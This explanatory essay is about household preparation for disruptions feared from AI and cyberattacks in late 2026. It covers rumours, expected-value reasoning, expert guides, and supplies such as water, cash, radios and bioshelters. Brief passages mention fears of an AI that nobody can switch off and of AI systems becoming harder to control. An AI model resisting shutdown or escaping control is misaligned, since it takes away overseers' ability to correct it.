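When people did mention AI, they often meant that hackers would use it. Lotz puts fears of AI-led cyberattacks first among the causes of the new interest, and Mills told her that people had become anxious when they learned that "fridges can all of a sudden become heaters", as British meat suppliers had found after that autumn's hacks. Charles Harry, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland who used to work for the NSA, told Watford that attacks had increased dramatically over the previous twelve months. People who store food because of such attacks fear that criminals and hostile states can easily break fragile systems. Soares fears an AI that nobody can switch off, which is a different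 risk, and Harry's evidence isn't relevant to it.

AI may also have contributed to the outages indirectly, by giving engineers more repairs than they could test properly. Bloomberg found "little evidence so far that rogue AI is to blame", but it also reported a growing view that some of the failures happened because organisations were rushing out software updates as AI tools found security flaws at a record pace. The FAA's failure did happen during a router upgrade, but routers are upgraded for many ordinary reasons.

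In one version of the blackout rumour, AI's role was to repair the internet. This version claimed that hackers would compromise everything connected to the internet on 17 November, that bank balances would show zero, and that the internet would then close for three months "while an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Blackout' conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026).

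The best evidence that fear of AI played a larger role is a Quinnipiac University poll from September, in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could pose an existential threat to humanity. The poll is weak evidence about shopping, because it came before the rush and stored food does almost nothing against such a threat. Widespread worry about AI also can't explain why Costco noticed a change in late October and not in September. It might have made people quicker to believe that a failed email service was the start of something worse. No one seems to have surveyed buyers about what they feared.

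Fear of rogue AI therefore probably explains only a small part of the buying. Fear of fragile technology explains more, and AI contributes to that fear because it helps attackers. The rumour itself may have prompted as much buying as either fear. Jeff Edelstein, who owns a survival shop in Los Angeles, told Fox LA that his customers were panicking and would "listen to anything people are saying online". He had no commercial reason to call them gullible, since he was selling them supplies.

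The clearest advice to prepare because of AI came after the rush had started. On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published an open letter to his family and friends. He recommended storing about two weeks of food and water, and some cash in case online banking failed, according to A1.ro's *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă* (2026), drawing on a report in India Today. He feared that AI could cause a crisis in 2027 worse than the COVID-19 pandemic. He named dangers including attacks on critical infrastructure, deliberate misuse, systems that become harder to control and people handing important decisions to machines. He also expected many of today's jobs to disappear within a decade, and wanted international cooperation and stricter rules for AI companies.

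Jurkovic's supplies would help mainly if infrastructure were attacked. His forecast is one researcher's judgement, and A1.ro rightly adds that no official body has announced such a crisis.

The British government detected the attack on its Department for Work and Pensions on the same day. On 2 December the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, commented on having a second bank account, which Downing Street called his personal view. Whatever caused the fault on 16 November, a second account could have helped a Chase customer that day, unless it was with another bank that also had trouble.

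## When does a high risk estimate justify preparing?

The two weeks of food and water that Jurkovic recommended to his family cost very little, while one of Ulrik Horn's bioshelters costs $39,000. Whether either is worth the money depends on how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do to the household, and how much of that harm the purchase would prevent, and a person's p(doom) doesn't determine any of these.

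### What a precaution is worth

One way to judge a precaution is by its expected value. List the ways the next few years might go. For each one, multiply its probability by the harm the household would suffer and by the share of that harm the precaution would prevent. Then add up the results and subtract the cost:

expected value = sum over all scenarios of (probability × share of harm prevented × harm) − cost

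A stockpile of tinned food prevents almost no harm if the shops stay open or if AI kills everyone, so nearly all its value comes from disruptions that people can survive. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, calls these "messy middle" scenarios and gives AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks as the most likely examples.

Jeff Kaufman reasons similarly in *Personal AI Planning*. He thinks extremely capable AI is probably coming, but if everyone ends up rich or dead, how well he saved or spent will hardly matter. So he chose solar panels by looking at historical returns and utility prices, and he books dance gigs a year or more ahead. According to Norman, he also recommends a reusable respirator. This is consistent with his reasoning because a respirator could help in a pandemic that most people survive.

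A higher p(doom) is not by itself a reason to store food, because stored food helps only in disasters that people survive. Suppose one woman gives extinction within five years a 50% chance and a survivable disruption a 2% chance, while her neighbour gives extinction 0.1% and a disruption 10%. The neighbour is far less frightened of AI but has five times as much reason to store food.

A high p(doom) can weaken the case for supplies. If someone expects a 10% chance of disruption provided humanity survives, a 50% chance of early extinction cuts the overall chance of needing the supplies to about 5%. But the two estimates often rise together, since a person who expects AI to overpower everyone probably expects it to break some payment systems first. That person would have a good reason to store food, but only because they expect more disruption.

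Some precautions are useful even if AI never causes a disaster. In *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, the Cambridge computer scientist Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a man who lost his Google account after a false fraud alert. Madhavapeddy advises keeping more control over one's email, because so many other accounts depend on it. This gives a household some protection from fraud and careless companies.

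### A $500 kit

Suppose a household is considering spending $500 on food, water, a radio and lights that will last five years. If there is a 10% chance of a serious disruption in that time, and the kit would then avert $10,000 of harm, its expected benefit is $1,000, or $500 after subtracting the cost. These numbers are all illustrative.

The break-even probability is the $500 cost divided by the $10,000 of harm averted, or 5%. The household only has to decide whether the chance of a disruption is above 5%, which is easier than working out whether it is 8% or 15%.

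| Harm the kit would avert | Break-even probability if it costs $500 | If it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $2,500 | 20% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 1% |
| $50,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The estimate of how much harm preparing would prevent matters most, because people are most likely to get it badly wrong. The cost is easy to look up, and the probability might be off by a factor of three or four, but the harm prevented could easily be off by a factor of fifty. An emergency kit might save a family $200 in spoiled plans and restaurant meals during a two-day power cut with shops open a few miles away, but it might keep someone alive during a month without deliveries.

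If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US regulators use, the kit would have to cut one person's risk of dying in the disruption by one in a thousand to prevent $10,000 of harm. Tinned food is unlikely to do that in a short blackout, but a suitable backup might do much better for someone who depends on refrigerated medicine or powered equipment.

The probability and harm estimates also have to describe the same event. Short disruptions are common but do little harm, while the long ones that would do $10,000 of harm are rare. A household that combines the probability of an ordinary blackout with the harm from a month-long collapse will greatly overestimate the kit's value.

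Each further purchase needs its own calculation. If the household spends another $500 to extend its supplies from two weeks to four, the extra food helps only in disruptions that last longer than two weeks. If the chance of such a disruption is 1% and the extra food would again avert $10,000 of harm, the expected benefit is $100. The second $500 is therefore not worth spending, even though the first was.

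### What do the guides for worried people recommend?

Norman's advice, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, largely follows this reasoning. He would spend "perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds" on preparation and then go back to helping prevent disasters. He recommends keeping enough food, water, medicine and other essentials for one or two weeks, improving passwords and backups, and agreeing on a way for relatives to check that an urgent message is real. He thinks people with plenty of space and money might reasonably store enough for a month or two, but the extra benefit is less clear to him.

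Norman's other suggestion is a respirator and filters, which cost about £20 to £40. At £30, they would be worth buying for a 0.3% chance of averting £10,000 of harm, though he adds that the respirator has to fit and the owner has to know how to use it. He is unsympathetic to prepping in general, which he calls "more like an aesthetic than a calculated choice".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is much more pessimistic about extinction than most people, but he is cautious about recommending preparations. When a reader asked about "no regrets" steps like stocking up on canned goods, his short answer in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) was that there were none "that you shouldn't have done anyway". He thought it was more useful to be ready to change plans if the world changed radically.

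Most of his guide is about larger decisions, such as borrowing heavily in the hope of never having to repay. He argues that most people who give up much of ordinary life get little in return, even if they are right about AI. Spending as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a few weeks, but then the bills have to be paid. People who have given up their other options also find it harder to admit a mistake. He wrote this in March 2023, well before the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, so he may have given too little weight to disruptions that a household could survive, though the date doesn't affect his points about debt and regret.

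Benjamin Todd, who used to run the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests bigger changes. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024), a guide published in his newsletter in December 2024, he suggests building up savings, finding a safe place outside the cities, and seeking citizenship of a country that is likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States. A second passport or a home in the countryside costs far more than Norman's few hundred pounds, and a rural move needs a separate calculation because it also changes people's work, travel and access to hospitals. Todd said in a 2025 podcast interview that he wasn't moving to the United States, partly because it was too much of a personal sacrifice.

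In the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), Todd answered the objection that preparation is pointless because AI will bring either death or abundance. He said people should put all their effort into the scenarios in which their actions make a difference, unless the other scenarios have something like 99% of the probability. This is a good way to decide what to prepare for, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. A kit that would avert $10,000 in losses is worth at most $100 if the scenarios in which it helps have a 1% chance, and at most $1,000 if they have a 10% chance.

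Norman recommends John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* with some reservations. Levin expects AGI within a decade and advises people to take the trip they have been putting off, because he thinks the outcome may be very good or very bad. Mowshowitz would also do a few long-wanted things early, so he and Levin differ mainly about how far to go.

### Reasons to buy now

The simplest argument for preparing is that basic supplies are cheap. Storing food that a family would eat anyway takes up space but adds little expense. However, this argument leaves out the time spent preparing. If Norman's week is worth $1,000 to the person who spends it, the total cost of the $500 kit is $1,500, and the break-even probability rises from 5% to 15%. Adding tins to the ordinary weekly shop saves time, most of which can go to something else. A few hours on passwords and backups would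 be a good use of it, since they also protect against everyday fraud.

For a moderately worried person, the best argument for keeping supplies is that they also protect against disasters unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians implied about a 16% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2031. If one in ten such events seriously disrupted a particular household, AI would add 1.6 percentage points to its risk of serious disruption, giving the kit an expected benefit of $160 from AI risk alone. That would justify spending $100 but not $500. In many places, protection against storms, floods, ordinary power failures and illness would justify the larger amount. A household that already has supplies for storms gets little from a second set bought for AI.

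Shops may also be empty by the time everyone is alarmed. With the same illustrative numbers, waiting would be better if every disruption came with a clear warning, there were no false alarms and shops had plenty of stock. The household would spend $500 only in the 10% of cases where it needed the kit, so its expected gain would be 10% of $9,500, or $950, compared with $500 from buying now. But waiting is better only if the household has more than about a 53% chance of both hearing the warning and still finding the supplies.

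Forecasters can usually predict a hurricane several days ahead, while a cyberattack on a payment system might come without warning. Respirators can run out quickly in a pandemic, as Norman points out. Rice and beans are easier to replace. The argument for stocking up early supports buying in a quiet month, but it is much weaker when everyone else is already buying, because the extra demand helps empty the shelves.

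### Reasons to hold back

A household can decide whether to buy a kit without a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Experts' estimates of that chance vary enormously, but the decision depends on the chance of a long local disruption, and the record of past storms and power failures is some guide to that. In the kit example, the household could overestimate the chance of disruption by a factor of two and still break even. Unreliable estimates are a much stronger objection to expensive precautions. A $50,000 precaution that would avert $200,000 of harm breaks even only if the chance of disaster is at least 25%, and no available evidence supports a figure that high with any confidence.

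People may also become afraid because their friends are. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode in which people around him acted on beliefs that "made little physical sense", and says another observer reported dozens of cases. He blames a local information cascade, in which each person treats the others' belief as evidence but adds no new evidence. If ten friends all say 50% because the first one did, their answers amount to one estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar complaint about AI researchers who live and work together.

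A cascade is a good reason to trust a group's figure less, but it doesn't prove the figure wrong. A lack of worry can also spread from person to person. Someone whose colleagues store no water at home may take that as evidence that nobody needs to, although the colleagues may never have thought about it.

Norman's main concern is that preparation takes attention away from prevention. One week in five years is less than half a per cent of a person's time, so the purchases can't be much of a distraction, but the following months of watching the news could be. Todd suggested picking about five good sources and reading them once a week or at the end of the day, and Madhavapeddy follows chosen websites through a feed reader to spend less time on social media. Most people who skipped buying tinned food wouldn't realistically do AI safety research instead. The sum can't settle the moral question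 of whether people who could do such research have a duty to do it.

### Acting when people disagree

A household can use other people's estimates if they cover the same event and period. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious disruption within five years at 20%, and a forecaster it trusts as much as itself says 2%. The simple average is 11%. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high figure, is about 6%. Both are above the kit's 5% break-even, so the household can buy the kit without deciding which estimate is right. If one average had been above 5% and the other below, the decision would have been so close that a mistake would have mattered little.

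People disagree about whose judgement to rely on. Mowshowitz tells readers not to adopt his view or anyone else's, and to build their own understanding if AI is going to affect their major decisions. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he had lost faith in official health bodies but still trusted his ability to spot individuals with good judgement, who had themselves listened to experts. Believing one has that ability is easier than checking it. A sensible friend's opinion is good enough for a $100 purchase, but a career decision is worth weeks of studying the arguments because a mistake would matter much more.

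Uncertainty also makes reversible steps more attractive. A family that changes its mind about stockpiling tinned food can eat it, but someone who has sold a house or left a profession may not be able to go back. The value of keeping a choice open, called option value, can be large. In the earlier example of a $50,000 precaution with a 10% chance of being needed, paying now loses $30,000 on average. If warnings are never false, waiting for one gains an average of $15,000 if it always comes in time, and $5,000 if it comes in time for only one disaster in three. The household therefore does best to plan its response in advance and keep its money for now.

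*How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, suggests writing a plan but not carrying it out yet, because acting on a mistaken prediction, for instance by cashing out all one's savings, could be ruinous.

The plan needs triggers, which are events chosen beforehand as the signal to act. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, Todd used the forecasting website Metaculus to follow the estimated chance of a nuclear attack on London, and thought he might leave town if it shot up. This let him ignore most of the war news. He also recommended Sentinel, a group that publishes roughly weekly updates on possible catastrophes.

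It is better to choose a trigger in a calm month, because in a crisis every piece of news can seem to demand action. A household might decide to refill its prescriptions and cancel trips if health agencies report a dangerous new disease spreading between people in two countries. It could also set a date, say eight weeks later, to return to normal if the disease hasn't spread further. Without an end date, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent. No trigger helps against an attack that comes without warning, so the basic supplies have to be at home already.

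### Did early preparation pay off before COVID-19?

People who argue for acting ahead of official advice most often have early 2020 in mind. By the start of February, China had about 17,000 known cases of Covid-19, while share prices were at record highs. Several people in Silicon Valley's rationalist community, which had long worried about AI, were already storing supplies and cancelling large gatherings. On 13 February, Vox ran a story mocking worries about the virus.

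The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned on 25 February that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and Canada's health minister advised people to store food and medicine the next day. By 29 February a Costco in Oregon had run out of toilet paper. A shopper in that town who waited for the official warning therefore had about four days before the crowds arrived. Someone who bought at the start of the month avoided the rush.

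Early knowledge of the virus was useful only to people who had some practical step to take. Shops ran short of some goods that spring, but most people could still buy food, so stocking up early mainly saved people some queues and trips to crowded shops. Buying masks early was probably more useful because they were hard to find. Todd moved to the countryside in time and found the following year much more pleasant than he thinks it would have been in London. His interviewer on the 2025 podcast had also heard about the virus early but felt unable to act on the information.

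The rationalist community's reputation for foreseeing the pandemic is also partly undeserved. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* counted posts about the virus on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. They jumped from about one a day to four or five only around 27 February, about a week after the stock market began to fall. A reply pointed out several earlier posts, including one from 11 February, so some members were early even though the forum as a whole was not. People outside the community were worried early too. By late January, masks had sold out in some North American shops, and 37% of Americans in a Morning Consult poll were very concerned about the virus spreading in their country.

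Even the people who really were early don't prove much about early warnings in general. People remember February 2020 because the disaster came. Far fewer remember who bought supplies for an epidemic that fizzled out, and those buyers have little reason to write about it. Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to retire. They knew far more about the danger than most people did, and the war didn't come. Judging whether early alarms deserve trust would require a list of all the alarms the same people raised, including those that came to nothing.

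Cheap supplies, though, can be worth buying even if most past alarms have been false. At a 5% break-even, a household could buy a new $500 kit for every alarm, throw each one away afterwards, and still break even if one alarm in twenty was real. In practice, the same kit would last through several alarms. The $50,000 precaution breaks even only if at least one alarm in four is real. The families who bought tinned food and water in November 2026 because of the blackout rumour were wrong about the blackout, but most of them can still use what they bought.

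## Which supplies help in which disruption?

A household needs a different substitute for each service that fails. The tins and bottled water that people bought in November 2026 don't help someone whose bank card has stopped working, and a household usually notices a refused payment or a dead phone long before it runs short of food. Official advice, though, mostly starts with the number of days that supplies should last.

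### How long should supplies last?

In November 2026 the European Commission published guidelines on helping people look after themselves for the first 72 hours of an emergency, while public help gets under way. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* reports that the guidelines are non-binding and let each country choose its own list of supplies. NDTV Profit's *UK Preparing For Emergency?* reports that Britain's "Be Ready" campaign also covers three days and recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day.

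Sweden recommends more. The checklist in the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Sju dagar* ("Seven Days") includes food for at least a week, and the agency's *Access to water during a crisis* allows three to five litres a day for an adult. Germany's civil protection office considers a ten-day supply ideal but three days' worth a useful start. FEMA advises Americans to store a US gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day for several days.

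| Authority | Period | Water per person per day | Water for four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 72 hours | Left to each country | – |
| Britain | 3 days | 3 litres | 36 litres |
| FEMA | Several days | 3.8 litres | 45 litres for three days |
| Germany | Ideally 10 days | 2 litres | 80 litres |
| Sweden | At least 7 days | 3–5 litres | 84–140 litres |

The daily amounts differ partly because they cover different uses. Germany's two litres are for drinking and cooking, while the Swedish and American figures also allow for some washing. British government advice gives 10 litres per person a day as the "most comfortable" amount, according to Which?'s *Emergency kit packing list*. At that rate, four people would need 120 litres for three days.

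Two recent blackouts give some idea of how long supplies need to last. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday. Most homes had it back by the next morning, so three days of supplies would have been more than enough. In Berlin, arsonists burned high-voltage cables on 3 January 2026 and cut off about 45,000 households in freezing weather. The last households got their power back on 7 January, and for them three days of supplies would have run out about a day too early.

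But most of Berlin still had electricity, and a family without power could take a bus to an open supermarket. The Iberian blackout, which like Berlin's was not caused by AI, closed shops across Spain and Portugal at once. If it had lasted as long as Berlin's, it would have been far harder to live through, because so few people would have had anywhere else to go.

Sweden's agency tells people in *Basics of home preparedness* that aid will go first to those who need it most, so a healthy household with a car should expect to wait longest. This is a good reason for such a household to store a week's supplies, even where the official figure is three days.

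A supply that lasts longer isn't always more useful. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, told NPR that people should start with the dangers where they live, and that some of them will never need weeks of food, as WXXI News reported. A woman in San Diego County in the same report mainly faces wildfire and has had to leave home quickly. She needs a bag she can put in the car, since she would leave a large store of water behind.

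Most people have done less than any of these governments ask. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), which covered 10,791 adults, about 35% thought a local power cut of three days or more was likely within two years, but only 13% felt that their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency. The survey also found that only 53% had a torch and 23% an FM radio, according to Fakti's *Britons urged to stock up on food, radios amid cyberattacks*.

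### Paying when a bank or a card fails

Payments can fail within seconds, even when shops have power and stock. A card payment passes from the shop's terminal to the company that handles the shop's payments, then over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. A backup payment method works only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed.

| What has failed | Account at a separate bank | Card on another network | Cash |
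|---|---|---|---|
| One bank's cards and app | Works | Works if another bank issued it | Works |
| One card network | Works if its card uses another network | Works | Works |
| The shop's terminals | No use at the till | No use | Works |
| Power across the area | No use in most shops | No use in most shops | Works if the shop can sell without its tills |

Banks, card networks and card terminals have all failed. Barclays' systems broke down on 31 January 2025, which was payday for many of its customers, and more than half of the bank's online payments failed. A card from another bank would have worked. On 1 June 2018 a faulty switch in one of Visa's British data centres stopped about 5.2 million payments across Europe over some ten hours, and customers needed a Mastercard or cash. In May 2022 a widely used model of card terminal failed in Germany. Several large chains couldn't take cards for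 days, so their customers needed cash however many bank accounts they had.

A second account has to be with a separate banking group because brands in the same group, such as Lloyds and Halifax, can run on the same technology. The online lender LHV Bank suggests checking whether the two banks share a banking licence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). The second account must already hold money, since nobody can transfer savings out of a bank whose systems are down. A card on a different network also protects against a failure like Visa's.

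For people who live in their overdraft, keeping an extra £200 in a second account costs about £80 a year at an interest rate of 40%, which is common in Britain. An unused credit card from another bank would be cheaper, and the consumer group Which? suggests an emergency credit card and a small amount of cash. Many people already have a second account. ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* cites research by Kroo Bank in which 47% of UK adults had more than one, though some of those accounts are presumably with the same banking group.

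Bank outages are usually short. Parliament's Treasury Committee counted 158 at nine large British banks and building societies between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling at least 803 hours, or about five hours each on average. The BBC reported that an ordinary fault is a more likely cause than a cyberattack. For most of these outages, a second card or cash for the day's shopping would be enough.

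For a longer disruption, *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, advises keeping SEK 1,000 (about $100) in cash per adult, which should cover a week of essential purchases. Small notes are best, because a shop with no working card terminal soon runs out of change. Cash machines need power and a network connection, so the money has to be at home beforehand. Cash at home can be stolen or burned, which is a good reason not to keep much more than the recommended sum.

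Phones can make several backups fail together. Someone who pays by phone, uses both banking apps on the same phone and receives security codes by text loses access to all of them when the battery dies. Sweden has a similar problem nationally, because most Swedes log in to their banks with the same digital identity, BankID. If an attack took BankID down, a plastic card and a memorised PIN could still work in a shop, and the Riksbank advises people to keep both for this reason. Dagens PS's *Ministern* therefore overstates the effect when it claims that almost all the country's banks would stop working at once.

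### Phones, maps and passwords

A home broadband router stops working when the power goes out, and so does a landline that runs through it. Mobile masts have backup batteries, but many last only a few hours. During the April 2025 blackout, customers in Spain and Portugal lost mobile service one area after another over the afternoon. A charged phone without service still works as a torch, a notebook and a map.

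Radio is the best backup source of news because one transmitter with its own generator can reach a whole region. According to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*, the "Be Ready" campaign recommends a battery-powered or wind-up FM radio and a written list of station frequencies. A car radio works too. Radios are easier to buy before demand rises. After the campaign began on 22 October, the British chain Robert Dyas sold 160% more radios than before, and several shops ran out of at least seven wind-up models, according to Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?*.

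A radio doesn't help separated relatives find one another, but they can agree in advance on a place to meet and on somebody in another region whom everyone will try to contact. They also need one another's phone numbers on paper, since few people remember more than two or three. The UK government's *Campaign Toolkit* suggests adding 105, the British number for reporting a power cut.

Satellite positioning works without a mobile network, so a phone with a downloaded map can still show its location. Sweden's checklist includes a paper map of the local area, which is useful if the phone's battery runs out. Printed copies of identity papers, insurance policies and prescriptions fit in one folder. They help when a website is down or when a family has to leave home and prove its identity elsewhere.

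Online accounts also need preparation, email most of all. Madhavapeddy warns that a thief who gets into the phone as well as the email can do more damage. Two-step verification, which requires a code as well as a password, protects against thieves but can lock out the owner if the code comes by text and the network is down. Many services offer one-time recovery codes for such cases. A printed set is useful if kept somewhere safe, away from the laptop, because a burglar who takes both can get into the account.

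### Getting through a power cut

A power cut takes out lights and most cookers. It also stops most gas central heating, because the boiler's pump and controls need electricity. A head torch and a power bank cost little and replace the two things people miss first, light and phone charging. A 20,000 mAh power bank can recharge a phone about four times, enough for most of a week of sparing use. A car charger can provide many more charges.

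No small item can replace heating. Falköping Municipality, in Sweden, warns that homes cool quickly in winter and advises people to gather in one room, hang blankets over the windows, cover the floor with rugs and build a den under a table. This works because a few bodies can warm a small enclosed space much better than a whole flat. Sleeping bags and extra bedding need no fuel and don't wear out.

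Most shopping lists include too little for keeping warm. Millions of Texan homes lost power in freezing weather during the storm of February 2021, and the state counted 246 deaths, attributing 161 of them to hypothermia. Many of those people probably had food in the kitchen. For a household in a cold climate, a way to heat one room, or a friend with a wood stove, may be worth more than a second week of tinned food.

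### How much water is two weeks' supply?

Taps can keep running for a while after the power fails because water from a tank on high ground flows downhill without a pump. The upper floors of tall buildings depend on pumps in the basement, so they often lose water first. Residents may not know how long the supply will last, so it is best to fill pans, bottles and the bath within the first hour.

For four people, the two-week supply that Nikola Jurkovic recommended to his family would require 56 gallons (about 212 litres) of water at FEMA's rate of one gallon per person per day. That weighs about 212 kilograms and needs nine 25-litre containers, which are awkward to store in a small flat. At the British rate of three litres per person per day, the total would be 168 litres.

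A family with less space can store several days' water and a way to treat more. Boiling kills germs, and so do purifying tablets if people follow the instructions, but neither removes chemicals or fuel. A hot-water tank may hold another 100 litres or more, although its owner needs to learn in advance how to drain it. The Swedish agency also suggests freezing water in plastic bottles. The ice keeps the freezer cold for longer and can be drunk once it melts.

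Long water outages are less common than power cuts, but they are much harder to manage without preparation. A person can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water. A household with $50 to spend should therefore buy water containers before freeze-dried meals.

### Food and medicine

Food runs out slowly in a power cut. An unopened fridge stays safely cold for about four hours, and a closed freezer for up to 48, according to the Swedish agency's guide to its *Sju dagar* films. The agency advises eating the fresh food first. A household can then eat from the freezer while it is still cold and leave the tins until last. In the Iberian blackout, most families could have eaten normally without opening a tin.

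The type of food matters more in a longer failure. Dry rice is cheap and keeps for years, but it needs water and fuel. Four people eating 2,000 calories a day would need about 31 kilograms of it for two weeks, and cooking that much takes roughly 60 litres of water, more than a quarter of the 212 litres. Tinned food costs more and weighs more because it already contains water. For a power cut, food that can be eaten cold is safer, along with a manual tin opener.

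Medicine can become urgent much sooner, and the cause may be a computer failure far from the pharmacy. In February 2024 hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes prescription claims for pharmacies across the United States. For about two weeks many pharmacies had trouble billing insurers. Some patients had to pay the full price or go without, even though the drugs were in stock. Someone who always refilled a prescription with two weeks' supply left could have waited.

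Not everyone can build up such a reserve, because insurers and doctors limit the supply of some drugs. "Be Ready" recommends a written list of medicines and doses, which at least lets a different pharmacist or doctor see what a patient takes. Many kinds of insulin keep for about four weeks at room temperature, so a short power cut is unlikely to spoil them, but heat can.

People who depend on powered equipment, such as an oxygen machine, need a backup that will run their particular device, and they should ask the supplier how long the backup will last. In Britain they can join the free Priority Services Register, which energy and water companies use to identify customers who may need extra help. Registering doesn't guarantee that the power stays on, so these households may have to plan to go elsewhere, such as a relative's house in another town or a hospital with generators.

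### How a bioshelter works

None of the supplies discussed so far protect against an engineered pathogen that spreads through the air. The simplest protection is a respirator that fits. US workplace rules rate a well-fitted half-face model as cutting the contaminants a wearer inhales to about a tenth of the level in the surrounding air. The filter itself can remove far more, but air leaks in around the face. Wearers can't eat with a respirator on, and few could sleep in one for a month.

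In a bioshelter, a fan draws outside air through a HEPA filter and pushes it into a room or tent. This raises the pressure inside slightly, so air flows out through small gaps and unfiltered air can't easily get in. Under the US standard, a HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the size that is hardest to filter.

With such a filter, three particles in 10,000 get through. If a poor seal lets just 1% of the incoming air slip round the filter, about 103 in 10,000 get through, 34 times as many. The seals and the door therefore matter more than a slightly better filter. Wind matters too, because a gust of 10 metres a second pushes on a wall with about 60 pascals of pressure, while hospitals typically keep protected rooms only a few pascals above the corridor. A tent inside a house avoids most of the wind pressure.

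The fan also keeps the occupants alive by bringing in fresh air, because a HEPA filter doesn't remove the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Four resting adults produce roughly 72 litres of it an hour. In a sealed room of 20 cubic metres, the concentration would reach 0.5%, a common workplace limit for an eight-hour day, in about an hour and a quarter. After about eight hours it would reach 3%, enough to cause headaches and laboured breathing. If the fan stops, the occupants have to restart it or open the door.

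Powering a 50-watt air-filter fan for a day isn't difficult, since a portable battery that stores one kilowatt-hour would run it for about 20 hours. A month would take 36 kilowatt-hours, which requires solar panels, a generator or working mains power. The mains may fail in a serious pandemic, when the household most needs clean air.

Waste is probably a harder problem. Four people produce around six litres of urine a day, and somebody has to take it outside. Each trip can bring the pathogen back in on clothes or skin unless there is a separate space for changing and washing. Most families would find a few weeks of this very hard.

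The worst weakness is timing, because people with COVID-19 could infect others before they had symptoms, and an engineered virus might spread unnoticed for longer. If one member of the family is already infected when they shut the door, the infection will spread inside even though the filter is cleaning the incoming air. Going in at every rumour would avoid this, but people who did so would lose their jobs long before it protected them from a real outbreak.

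There is good evidence for parts of the design. Laboratories test HEPA filters to published standards, and hospitals use filtered rooms at raised pressure to protect transplant patients from mould spores, though those rooms have engineers to check them and nurses to bring meals. Fønix, Ulrik Horn's bioshelter company, doesn't appear to have published an independent test of a complete shelter with people living in it. A buyer should ask for particle counts measured inside and outside the shelter, with the door in use and the fan on battery power, because a filter certificate alone doesn't show how well the whole shelter works.

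### When the supplies are the danger

Carbon monoxide from portable generators kills about 100 people a year in the United States, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The gas has no smell, and a generator in a garage or beside a window can fill a bedroom with it. In Galicia, it killed a couple and their adult son during the Iberian blackout, reportedly while they were running a generator to power a breathing device. The Texas storm figures include 19 deaths from carbon monoxide.

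A generator should run outdoors, at least six metres from the house, with its exhaust pointing away from doors, windows and any bioshelter's air intake. Any home that burns fuel should have a battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm, which costs far less than a generator. Boden Municipality's *Home preparedness* advises people using alternative heaters to open a window and to switch the heaters off before they sleep. A battery is enough for someone who only needs to charge phones and run a lamp, and it produces no exhaust fumes.

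Stored petrol is a fire risk, especially for people who buy it in a hurry. British rules let a household keep up to 30 litres in suitable containers without notifying anyone. In March 2012, a minister suggested keeping some in a jerrycan ahead of a possible fuel strike, which never took place. Later that month, a woman in York suffered burns to about 40% of her body while pouring petrol from one container to another in her kitchen with the cooker on.

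Protective equipment can kill people who haven't practised with it. Sam Altman's stockpile included Israeli military gas masks. During the 1991 Gulf War, several Israelis suffocated in gas masks because they had left the plug in the filter.

Guns are probably the most dangerous item on the usual prepper's list. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed about 26 million adults for up to 12 years. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at more than three times the rate of men who didn't, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women. Some owners bought the gun because they already meant to die, so the gun can't account for the whole difference. But about half of the owners' gun suicides happened more than a year after the purchase, so such buyers are unlikely to explain most of it.

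People buy guns to prepare for a breakdown because they expect their neighbours to attack them. Neither the Iberian blackout nor the Berlin one led to widespread violence. A longer collapse might, but until then the gun is in the house every day, including any day when its owner is suicidal.

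## Does moving to the countryside make people safer?

People who want to be out of the city when disaster strikes can live in the countryside all the time, keep a retreat to drive to in an emergency, or pay for a place in one that a company runs. "Henry", the AI researcher who planned a bioshelter, turned to buying land in California for a more permanent one, according to Rob Price's interview with him. New Geography's *The Bug Out Mindset* points out that people with ordinary incomes also buy rural retreats or take up homesteading, and for them the cost is serious.

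| Plan | What it should provide | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the countryside | Fewer contacts, distance from targets and unrest, a well and a garden, no last-minute journey | Distance from hospitals; reliance on fuel, medicine and spare parts |
| Keeping a retreat | The same, without giving up a city job | Late warning, blocked roads, travel bans, hostile neighbours |
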